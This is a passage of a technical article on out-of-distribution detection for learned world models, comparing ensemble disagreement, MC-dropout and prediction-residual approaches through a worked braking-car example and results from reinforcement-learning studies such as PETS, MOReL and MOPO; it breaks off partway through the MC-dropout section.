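# Out-of-distribution detection for learned world models: ensemble disagreement, MC-dropout and dynamics-based methods compared

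## What it means for a learned model to meet an unfamiliar situation

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning system faces something unlike its training data. A system learns from examples that follow some probability distribution, and a new case is out of distribution (OOD) when that distribution would rarely or never produce it. The difference may lie in the situation itself or in how the world responds to it. Most research has studied systems that label single images or records. The problem is different for systems that act, because each action affects what the system observes next. The practical aim, as described in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), is to notice unfamiliar conditions within a few steps so that the system can fall back on something safe. An autonomous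 car, for example, could park itself at the side of the road.

### World models, policies and imagined futures

A policy is the learned rule that picks an action from what the system observes. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. Writers use the term "world model" loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. The dynamics model, which predicts the next state, matters most for out-of-distribution detection. It is a learned approximation of p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′ given the current state s and the action a.

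In a simple example, a car's dynamics model uses the current speed and the commanded braking to predict the speed half a second later. All its training data come from dry roads and speeds of up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). In case A, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the controller commands braking at 6 m/s² for 0.5 s, so the car loses 6 × 0.5 = 3 m/s and ends at 17 m/s. The training data contain many examples like this, and the model predicts them well.

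Unlike a speed, which is one number, a camera image contains many thousands, most of them irrelevant to braking. World models that work from images therefore usually compress each observation into a latent state, a compact internal code, and predict the next code. Zhu warns against confusing this code with the true state of the world, because the encoder builds it from whatever the sensors recorded and may discard something that matters. If an encoder turned every image into the same constant, the next code would be perfectly predictable but useless to a planner. A small prediction error in latent space is therefore weaker evidence of a good model than a small error in predicted speed.

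Feeding the model's predictions back into it produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of future states predicted without new observations. If the car starts at 20 m/s and brakes hard for three seconds, its model predicts speeds of 17, 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2 m/s. A planner can compare many rollouts and pick the actions that lead to the best one. Rollouts can also be used to train a policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a policy may never use the model again after deployment, yet can still carry the model's biases. *MEND* (2026), a proposal for catching and correcting bad predictions in world models, explains that errors accumulate in longer rollouts because every step depends on earlier ones. Planners commonly limit the damage by carrying out only the first action of a plan and then planning again from a fresh observation.

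### Two ways to leave the training data

In case B the car is travelling at 45 m/s (162 km/h), faster than anything in its training data. The road is dry and the brakes work as before, so the same half-second of braking slows the car to 42 m/s. Case C repeats case A on ice. The starting speed is 20 m/s and the commanded deceleration is still 6 m/s², but the tyres slip and the car slows only to 19.25 m/s, an actual deceleration of 1.5 m/s².

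| Case | Speed before | Commanded braking | Road | Speed after 0.5 s | What differs from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | dry | 17 m/s | nothing |
| B | 45 m/s | 6 m/s² | dry | 42 m/s | the input |
| C | 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | ice | 19.25 m/s | the response to the input |

Case B is an input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift. The distribution p(x) of the model's inputs, here x = (s, a), has changed, but the law of motion p(s′ | s, a) has not. Case C is a dynamics shift, in which p(s′ | s, a) has changed and p(x) may be unchanged. Nasvytis and colleagues use different names for nearly the same division. Their sensory anomalies, such as a smudge on a camera lens, alter the observations but not the environment's dynamics, while their semantic anomalies, such as a change in gravity, alter the dynamics. Input shift is slightly broader than sensory anomaly because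 it includes case B, where the speedometer works correctly. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built the same division into a set of simulated tests. Four of their anomalies corrupt the sensors through noise, shutdown, miscalibration or slow drift. The other four change the physics through wind from the left or right, altered gravity, or altered properties of the machine, such as limb lengths or engine power.

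Input shifts and dynamics shifts are harder to tell apart once a system keeps moving. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a detector should judge the whole transition (s, a, s′) within a running loop of action and observation, because a state alone gives too little information. A dynamics shift soon causes an input shift, because a car that cannot slow down reaches junctions at speeds it never had there in training. A sensor fault can also look like a dynamics shift. If the speedometer sticks at 20 m/s on a good road, braking appears in the model's data to no longer slow the car, as it would on ice.

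### Why the model can be wrong without any sign of it

A neural network returns an answer for any input of the right shape. Training adjusts the network until its average error on the training examples is small, but places few limits on its answers to other inputs. *Deep SPI* (2025), a study of how to improve policies safely with world models, concludes that developers can therefore be certain only of a world model's average accuracy on its training data. In the paper's worked example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where the true reward is negative, which leads a policy that relies on the model to go there.

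A network can be highly confident in a wrong answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show an image classifier that misread one picture as a typewriter keyboard with 83 per cent certainty and another as a stone wall with 88 per cent. World models that generate images can make equally plausible-looking errors. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained such a model on video from 200 simulated control tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where the data were sparse. They explain that, given an unseen maze, such a model might draw the player and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training set, so that all its later predictions take place in the wrong maze.

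Hansen and Wang conclude that such failures are mainly due to poor data coverage. That account fits case B well but case C less well, because the data cover 20 m/s with firm braking about as well as they can cover any input. But they contain no record of the same input with a different outcome.

The error in case C is also large enough to matter. Stopping distance is v²/2a, so for a car travelling at 20 m/s, the model's deceleration of 6 m/s² implies a stop in 33 metres. On the ice, the car decelerates at 1.5 m/s² and needs 133 metres. A planner can make the problem worse than choosing actions at random would, because it searches for actions with good predicted outcomes and so tends to pick those whose outcomes the model overestimates. Wang and colleagues single out this danger.

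A model can predict correctly even when its input is out of distribution. One that has in effect learned to subtract 3 m/s will correctly predict 42 m/s in case B, at a speed absent from its training data. Mittag and colleagues describe the general case, in which a system is displaced into unfamiliar states but each transition remains perfectly predictable. Whether an alarm is useful there depends on whether the operator wants to detect novelty or error, and much of the disagreement over methods stems from that choice.

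### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, so more data would not reduce it, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and would shrink with more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but can look up only the second answer in a dictionary. In the car, the aleatoric uncertainty comes from gusts of wind and small changes in brake temperature, which make repeated runs of case A end at 16.9 or 17.1 m/s as well as 17. Doubt about what the brakes do at 45 m/s is epistemic. A detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty, because one that responded to aleatoric uncertainty would raise an alarm in every gust.

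The split depends on what the model can read from its inputs. If the car were trained on both dry and icy roads but the model received only speed and brake command, the same input would lead sometimes to 17 m/s and sometimes to 19.25 m/s. The effect of ice would be noise to that model, because no amount of further driving would let it predict which speed to expect. With a camera or a road thermometer added, the model could learn the same variation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a classification example in which two overlapping groups separate cleanly once the learner receives a second measurement.

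Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, apply this reasoning to a world model that predicts how a pusher moves a block across a surface. If the model cannot identify a quantity from its inputs, that quantity behaves like irreducible noise for the model. Their disturbances can therefore be ordered by how visible they are in the inputs. Strange action commands are plainly visible because actions are an input. Changed friction shows only in how the block moves from one frame to the next. An outside shove does not show in the input at all before it lands.

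More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from point 0, where the labels are coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the label at point 1 but has no effect at point 0. The uncertainty about point 1 therefore stays at one bit however many examples arrive from point 0, and a single observation at point 1 removes it. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. If a car has a road-surface sensor but was trained only on dry roads, its uncertainty about ice is of the second kind. It would learn a good deal about ice from one skid but nothing from another million dry stops.

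The car in case C does not even have the sensor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that if the world may change without notice, as when somebody swaps the coin partway through a series of tosses, predicting and assessing uncertainty both become difficult or even impossible.

### Before the action and after it

Before the car brakes, a detector has only the model's own predictions. Half a second later, it also has a speedometer reading. Khan and Šiljak test two settings that differ in a similar way. In the first, which they call open loop, the model receives one real frame and a list of actions, then keeps predicting from its own output. A planner uses a model this way when it compares imagined futures. In the second, monitoring, the model predicts a single step from the last three real frames, so a change in the world can at least reach its input.

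Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models given the same input. MC-dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and uses the spread of its outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Both need only an input, so a planner can compute them before acting, at every step of an imagined rollout. They can also be computed after the action, on each new observation, but they do not compare the prediction with the outcome. The prediction residual, also called surprise, is the gap between the predicted next state and the observed one. It can be computed only after the action, so a planner cannot use it to compare possible manoeuvres before carrying one out.

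In case B, a detector can give a warning immediately because a speed of 45 m/s is itself unusual. In case C, the model's input (20 m/s and a command of 6 m/s²) is identical to its input in case A, so any score computed from that input alone must be the same on ice as on asphalt. The first evidence of ice is in the next speed reading, so a warning cannot come before then.

How much a late warning matters depends on the situation. The icy stop takes about 13 seconds, so a warning after the first half-second leaves nearly all of that time to steer away or alert the driver. Some detectors wait longer by design. Danesh and Fern compare observations with forecasts made Δ steps earlier, so their method needs at least Δ steps to detect an anomaly, but slow faults such as sensor drift may only show up with a long Δ.

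### Measuring a detector

A detector produces a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. To test one, researchers usually start an anomaly at a known moment, the onset, and measure three quantities. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm at a chosen threshold. Detection delay is the number of time steps between the onset and the alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a proof that the area under it equals this probability.

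Suppose four ordinary stops score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two icy stops score 4 and 6. The icy stop has the higher score in seven of the eight possible pairs of an icy and an ordinary stop, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A threshold of 4 flags both icy stops but also one of the four ordinary stops, a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent. A threshold of 6 removes the false alarm but misses one of the icy stops. If the ice begins at step 100 of a drive and the score first reaches the threshold at step 104, the delay is four steps, or two seconds. A car braking from 20 m/s on that ice covers 37 metres in that time.

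The AUROC of 0.875 does not depend on the operator's choice of threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to running one. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on evaluation, notes that two detectors with equal areas can differ sharply at the threshold that matters. For rare anomalies, that threshold is usually one with very few false alarms, a region that *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) raises concerns about. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but in a car that checks itself every half-second it means more than one false alarm a minute. Conformal prediction addresses this directly by using held-out data to set a threshold with a known bound on the error rate for similar data.

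A detector's score also depends on which normal steps are used for comparison. Mittag and colleagues note that a dynamics model's errors tend to grow during an ordinary run, so a test that compares late, anomalous steps with early, normal ones credits the detector for this growth. They describe an earlier benchmark on a simulated moon lander, where one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the normal steps came from the same point in an undisturbed run.

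### What the three camps claim

Supporters of ensembles hold that separately trained models make similar predictions where the training data constrained them and different predictions where it did not. On this view, their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty and gives a warning before anything has gone wrong. MC-dropout is based on the same idea but requires training only one network. If that network is run repeatedly with different parts switched off, the variation in its predictions should indicate how uncertain it is.

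The third approach compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) states the assumption behind it, that a model that is reasonably accurate on its training distribution will make measurable errors on data from outside that distribution. The paper also assumes that a policy trained on the same data will be less reliable in the same situations. Mittag and colleagues, who use prediction errors themselves, concede that a large error is ambiguous, because some ordinary transitions are hard to predict.

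## The case for ensemble disagreement

A neural network starts with random weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit the examples. Many different settings of the weights fit the same examples about equally well, and the random start and the order of the examples determine which one a training run reaches. Where examples are dense, all these settings must give nearly the same prediction, since otherwise they would not fit the data well. The predictions can differ where examples are sparse, because there is little data to force them to agree. Several networks trained on the same data from different random starts should therefore agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones.

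Supporters read this scatter as epistemic uncertainty because it shrinks in a sparse region when the networks train on new examples from there. Random effects such as gusts of wind should not cause lasting disagreement, because with enough examples every network comes to predict the same average outcome and the same amount of noise around it.

Most early work on combining networks used it to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used it to measure uncertainty. In one test they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The ensemble's averaged prediction spread probability more evenly over the ten digit classes when the input was a letter, and the effect grew as they added networks.

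In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) applied the method to learned dynamics with an algorithm called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times less experience than one leading algorithm that learns without a world model, and 125 times less than another. Its dynamics model became the standard design for work with low-dimensional states, such as joint angles and speeds.

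### Inside a probabilistic ensemble

A probabilistic ensemble consists of several dynamics models, called members, that each predict a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. The variance tells a planner how widely outcomes should scatter around the mean. Each member learns both numbers by minimising the Gaussian likelihood loss, which for a single observed value y is, up to a constant,

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

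The first term penalizes an error more heavily when the predicted variance is small. The second term grows with the variance, so a member cannot keep its loss low by predicting enormous noise everywhere. Suppose a car's speed after braking typically differs from the prediction by 0.2 m/s. The loss is −1.11 if the predicted standard deviation σ is 0.2, −0.30 if σ is 0.1, and −0.79 if σ is 0.4. The loss is lowest when σ matches the typical error, so the network learns how noisy the stops are without noise labels in the data.

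The predicted variance measures aleatoric uncertainty and is a poor indicator of unfamiliar inputs. Chua and colleagues point out that a single network's variance takes arbitrary values outside the training distribution, where no examples constrain it. PETS therefore also needs several ensemble members.

Chua and colleagues use bootstrapping to make the ensemble members differ. Each member gets its own dataset of the same size as the full one, drawn from it at random with replacement. Some examples appear several times in a member's dataset, and about 37 per cent do not appear at all. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this loss of data made their ensembles worse. Random starting weights and a random order of examples gave them enough variety, so they trained every network on the full dataset.

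PETS uses trajectory sampling to evaluate each plan with the ensemble. It makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward step by step. At every step, one ensemble member predicts a mean and a variance for the particle's next state, and PETS samples the state from that distribution. In one variant, each particle switches to a random member at every step, while in the other it keeps the same member throughout the rollout. The planner then picks the plan with the highest average reward over its particles.

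In PETS, a plan that leads to states unlike the training data produces widely scattered particles, and its average reward falls if some of them earn low rewards. PETS does not flag disagreement or explicitly penalize it. When each particle uses the same ensemble member throughout the plan, differences among particles that share a member reflect aleatoric uncertainty, and differences between the members' averages reflect epistemic uncertainty.

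Chua and colleagues tested how much each component of PETS contributed. Probabilistic ensembles performed best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart, and single networks without a predicted variance performed worst. Of the other two variants, a single network with a predicted variance did better than an ensemble without one. The success of PETS therefore depends at least as much on modelling noise as on disagreement. Good control is also only indirect evidence of good detection.

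For a single step, the separation of the two uncertainties is exact. With M members, the total variance of the combined prediction is

σ\*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ\*)²

where μ\* is the average of the members' means. The first part is the mean of the variances, or the noise that the members predict. The second is the variance of the means, or their disagreement.

### Five predictions for the braking car

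Suppose the car's ensemble has five members, and each predicts a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s in every case. In case A, the car brakes from 20 m/s on a dry road, and the members' mean predictions are 17.0, 17.1, 16.9, 17.0 and 17.0 m/s. The mean of the variances is 0.2² = 0.04. The means average 17.0 and have a variance of 0.004, so the total variance is 0.044. Disagreement makes up 9 per cent of that total.

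In case B, with the car braking from an unfamiliar 45 m/s, the means are 42.0, 40.5, 43.1, 39.4 and 41.0 m/s. Their average is 41.2 and their variance is 1.604. Disagreement accounts for 98 per cent of the total variance of 1.644. The standard deviation of the means has risen twentyfold, from 0.06 to 1.27 m/s. The car actually slows to 42 m/s, so the average prediction is wrong by 0.8 m/s.

Researchers also use other formulas to score disagreement. The simplest is the largest pairwise distance, the gap between the two members whose predictions are furthest apart, which is 0.2 m/s in case A and 3.7 m/s in case B. It is easy to compute but depends on the size of the ensemble, because adding a member can widen the gap but never narrow it.

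Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use the Jensen-Rényi divergence. They object that the usual variance across an ensemble's predictions mixes noise with lack of knowledge. Their score for K members with predicted distributions p₁ to p_K is

u = H(average of the pₖ) − average of the H(pₖ)

where H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They use the version H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz, which allows an exact calculation for Gaussian predictions. If all the members predict the same distribution, averaging changes nothing and the score is zero. If they predict different ones, the average is more spread out than its parts.

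For the car, this score is 0.05 in case A and 1.53 in case B. It depends on the size of the disagreement relative to the predicted noise. If every member in case B had predicted a standard deviation of 2 m/s instead of 0.2, the variance of the means would still be 1.604, but the score would fall to 0.17. The score also stops rising at log 5, or about 1.61, once five equally wide distributions no longer overlap, so it is better for detecting disagreement than for measuring its size.

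*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) uses a related score that has no such ceiling. It compares each pair of members with a compromise distribution between the two and averages over all pairs. When two members predict the same variance σ², their contribution reduces to d²/(8σ²), where d is the distance between their means. This gives 0.03 in case A and 12.5 in case B.

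| | Case A: dry, 20 m/s | Case B: dry, 45 m/s | Case C: ice, 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the means | 0.06 m/s | 1.27 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.2 m/s | 3.7 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.05 |
| Pairwise score of Frauenknecht and colleagues | 0.03 | 12.5 | 0.03 |
| Error of the average prediction | 0 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 2.25 m/s |

Case C has the same input as case A, so every score is unchanged, although the error is nearly three times as large as in case B. Khan and Šiljak trace this kind of failure to an assumption that supporters usually leave unstated. Supporters argue that spread is wide where training data were thin, but they also assume that a change in the world will show up as an unfamiliar input. That assumption fails on ice, at least until the skidding car reaches unfamiliar states.

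### Acting on the score

Most methods that use disagreement apply it to imagined rollouts, before the system acts. Many come from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward outside that data, no new experience will correct it.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, put a hard boundary around the known region. Their detector marks a situation and action as unknown when

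max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ > threshold

where fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that member i predicts. An imagined rollout that enters the unknown region moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ. With a threshold of 1 m/s, the car's imagined stop from 45 m/s would end in HALT and the stop from 20 m/s would go ahead. A policy that learns inside this altered model has a strong reason to stay where the members agree.

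Kidambi and colleagues prove that no policy can do much better in the altered model than in the real environment, provided that the model is accurate wherever the detector marks the situation as known. In practice nobody can check that condition, because doing so would require knowing the true dynamics. Ensemble disagreement is used as a substitute for that check, so the proof gives a reason for the design but does not show that any particular ensemble meets the condition.

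Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the boundary with a gradual penalty. The policy learns from an adjusted reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where r is the ordinary reward, u an estimate of the model's error, and λ a weight that the designer chooses. If u is the spread of the means, λ is 5 and both stops earn an ordinary reward of 10, the adjusted reward is 9.7 in case A and 3.7 in case B. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, whereas a hard boundary would end the rollout.

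MOPO's original u is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, though later work often cites MOPO as an example of disagreement. For the car, u would be 0.2 in all three cases, so the penalty would be the same at 45 m/s as at 20 m/s. In real networks, however, the predicted variances may also rise on unfamiliar inputs. When Yu and colleagues substituted a disagreement penalty, it did about as well as the original on standard benchmarks and worse on two tasks that required the policy to leave the training data. Both penalties did much better than none.

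Methods in the style of MOPO nevertheless now typically use ensemble disagreement as their penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a version for real robots that likewise penalises epistemic uncertainty in imagined transitions.

As Khan and Šiljak describe it, Plan2Explore treats disagreement among one-step predictors as a bonus rather than a penalty. It steers towards places where the predictors disagree because new data from there would teach the model most. Chua and colleagues warn that an explorer that cannot separate uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to randomness may keep returning to something random, where there is nothing to learn.

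Frauenknecht and colleagues use disagreement to decide how long a rollout should be. Their algorithm, MACURA, starts imagined rollouts from states the system has really visited and trains the policy on the results. Long rollouts give the policy more varied experience but also give errors more time to accumulate. An earlier method gradually lengthened all rollouts on a fixed schedule, which treats the model as equally accurate everywhere. MACURA continues each rollout only while

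u(s, a) < κ

where u is the pairwise score from the table and κ is here a threshold, not a penalty. With a threshold of 1, a rollout in which the car brakes from 20 m/s could run to a standstill. One in which the car accelerates from 28 m/s would stop soon after it passed the 30 m/s limit of the training data, once the members began to diverge.

Frauenknecht and colleagues support the design with a bound on how far a policy's real reward can fall below its imagined reward. The bound grows with rollout length and with the model's worst error inside the trusted region. The threshold κ is meant to keep that error small, and the bound covers only rollouts that stop before leaving the region. Frauenknecht and colleagues also report that MACURA learned faster and reached better final performance than comparable methods on a standard set of simulated robots.

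### How closely disagreement tracks error

Better policies do not prove that a score finds the model's mistakes. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether scores find these mistakes, by comparing scores from the same kind of ensemble with the true error of its next-state predictions. They ran the test on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

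They used two kinds of unfamiliar data. For the first, they trained a model on data from one policy and tested it on data from others. They designed the second to reproduce the problem that matters in offline learning. They trained policies inside the model with no penalty, picked the five whose rewards the model overestimated most, and recorded the states and actions from those policies' imagined rollouts. They then loaded each state and action into the simulator to see what would really have happened.

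The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true error. A value of 1 means the score puts the errors in exactly the right order, and 0 means it is unrelated to their order.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of total variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
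| Largest pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One member against the rest (KL divergence) | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The best score was the square root of the total variance, which includes both predicted noise and disagreement. The largest pairwise distance, which measures only disagreement, was nearly as good. Two scores that depend on the detailed shape of the predicted distributions did badly, so a poorly chosen formula can miss useful information in an ensemble. On HalfCheetah, all the useful scores became weaker when a policy had exploited the model, which they are meant to prevent.

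Lu and colleagues also tested how well the scores detected large errors. When they labelled the largest 10 per cent of errors as abnormal, total variance and largest pairwise distance both reached an AUROC of 0.90. For the largest 1 per cent, both reached 0.93. These are strong results, but because large errors are rare, AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false. Averaged over possible thresholds, only about a quarter of the alarms for the largest 1 per cent were correct. Some of the others may have been errors just below the cut-off.

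The scores were worse at detecting distance from the training data. When Lu and colleagues labelled the 10 per cent of cases furthest from any training example as abnormal, the AUROC fell to 0.79 for total variance and 0.77 for the largest pairwise distance. The members of an ensemble can agree closely even far from their training data, which suits a planner that needs only an estimate of error but not an operator who wants to be told about every new situation.

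Another finding is that errors in long rollouts came in spikes rather than growing steadily as the rollout moved away from the data, and the model often returned to realistic states after a spike. A score that detects the spikes therefore makes longer rollouts usable. Lu and colleagues combined 20-step rollouts with a penalty based on total variance and an automatically adjusted weight, and their average benchmark score was 43 per cent higher than MOPO's. They changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

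In the MOReL experiments, Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a model with no safeguard. These policies often did as well as the best model-free methods, but after a few hundred rounds of improvement, their performance in the real simulator could collapse on three of the four robots. With the HALT state, learning stayed stable, and the reward in the altered model never substantially exceeded the reward in the real simulator. A substantial gap should have appeared if the detector had regularly missed places where the model was too optimistic.

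All this evidence has two limits. Lu and colleagues used deterministic simulators, so their study cannot show whether disagreement stays low under real noise. The states were also short lists of physical quantities. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) consider disagreement a well-established guide to accumulated error in models that predict such states, but they dispute that the result carries over to models that predict latent states.

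### Errors that all the members share

Disagreement can reveal an error only if the members make different errors. They learn from the same data, usually have the same architecture, and may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose the car's brakes overheat above 40 m/s and slow it by only 2 m/s in half a second. If all five members have learned to subtract 3 m/s at any speed, they will predict that the car slows from 45 m/s to 42 m/s. Their disagreement will be close to zero, even though the car will slow only to 43 m/s.

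Frauenknecht and colleagues state the underlying assumption that disagreement is informative about error if each member has enough capacity to represent the true dynamics. For example, five straight lines fitted to a dense set of points will nearly coincide, even where the true curve bends away from them. Flexible networks reduce this risk because their predictions can diverge outside the data, although this is not guaranteed.

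In the digit experiment by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the networks agreed more about "I" than about any other letter. Letters were outside the training classes, but every network had learned the same resemblance between "I" and the digit 1. Lu and colleagues suggest a similar cause for confident predictions far from the training data. A network's internal features may place distant inputs close together, which leaves its later layers little to distinguish them by.

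Supporters can respond by making the members more varied, for example by bootstrapping. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also suggest explicitly training the networks to make less correlated predictions. But they cite an earlier result on ensembles of decision trees that bounds the ensemble's error by a combination of how accurate the members are and how correlated their predictions are. Making the members more varied may therefore gain nothing if it makes each one worse, as the trouble Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had with bootstrapping illustrates.

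Khan and Šiljak, who studied an image-based world model, doubt that more variety among ensemble members would help when the relevant information never enters the prediction. If no member represents a change in the dynamics, that change cannot make their predictions differ, however they were initialised. Variety can help with the overheating brakes, because some members might have made different predictions for an untested speed, but not with the ice, because the dry-road data support a prediction of about 17 m/s from every member.

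### The cost of several models

An ensemble of M networks has M times as many parameters as a single network and takes M times as much computation to train. It also takes M times as many predictions whenever a planner computes the score. A planner that compares 100 plans of six steps each needs 600 predictions from a single model and 3,000 from an ensemble of five.

Training several networks is rarely a serious obstacle for low-dimensional states. MOReL used four networks with two layers each, and ensemble members can train in parallel because they do not interact. Small ensembles also give most of the benefit, at least for accuracy. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2 per cent with one network to 19.1 per cent with five, and only to 18.7 per cent with ten. The best ensemble size for detecting errors is less certain. Lu and colleagues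 found no consistent pattern, and their best-performing settings used between 6 and 13 models, depending on the robot and the dataset.

The objection is stronger when the world model is a large network that processes images. One answer is to duplicate only a small part of it, as Seo and colleagues do by training an ensemble of predictors on the latent states of a single pretrained world model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention distillation, in which one smaller network learns to imitate the ensemble. This saves memory after training, but the smaller network would have to learn the spread of the ensemble's predictions as well as their average to preserve the disagreement.

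Ensemble members can also share most of their parameters and differ only in their final layers. This kind of ensemble takes the least compute to train, but its members are more likely to make the same errors, because a mistake in the shared layers affects all of them.

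## The case for MC-dropout

MC-dropout uses a single network, the extreme case of parameter sharing. It builds on dropout, an established technique for reducing overfitting, which occurs when a network learns accidental details of its training examples. At each training step, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability p, called the drop rate. It divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p to keep the average signal the same.

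Developers normally turn dropout off after training and make each prediction with the whole network. MC-dropout (MC stands for Monte Carlo, or estimation by random sampling) keeps it on during prediction. Each pass through the network omits a different random selection of units, so repeated passes on the same input give slightly different predictions. Training penalises the errors of every thinned-out network it samples, which pulls these predictions together on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

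### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

That intuition resembles the one behind ensembles. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave this intuition a mathematical basis. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution p(ω) over its weights ω and uses the data to infer a posterior distribution, in which weights that fit the data well are more probable. Predictions average over all possible weights, and the disagreement among the predictions from different weights is epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of realistic size, so researchers approximate it as closely as possible with a simpler distribution q(ω).

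Gal and Ghahramani choose the q that dropout generates. It consists of a fixed matrix of weights for each layer, with columns set to zero at random. The best q of this kind minimises

−∫ q(ω) log p(data | ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is large when networks drawn from q fit the data badly. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. Ordinary dropout training already minimises an estimate of the first term, obtained by drawing one random set of dropped units for each training example. The second term is approximately a multiple of the squared weights, which is the weight decay penalty that developers often add to keep weights small. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits q.

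The derivation proves that dropout training optimizes q within a particular family of distributions, but not that the best q in that family is close to the true posterior. Most of the dispute over MC-dropout is about how close it is.

### The mean and variance of T passes

To use the method, a developer runs the trained network T times on the same input with dropout on. If ŷₜ is the prediction from pass t, the predictive mean and variance for a single output are

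ȳ = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance = τ⁻¹ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ȳ²

where τ⁻¹ is the variance of the noise, which this basic version takes to be the same for every input. The rest is the variance of the T predictions.

Suppose the car brakes from an unfamiliar 45 m/s and four passes predict 42.6, 40.8, 43.0 and 41.6 m/s. Their mean is 42.0 and their variance is 0.74. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s would add 0.04 to the variance, for a total of 0.78. An alarm can use the 0.74 alone, because adding the same constant to every score does not change their order. MC-dropout gives no more warning of ice than an ensemble would, because the model's input is the same on ice as on a dry road.

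Gal and Ghahramani tested MC-dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, predicting values well beyond the end of the record. With dropout off, the network gave a plainly wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. Turning dropout on still gave a wrong mean, but the spread was wide. They used 1,000 forward passes to draw their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

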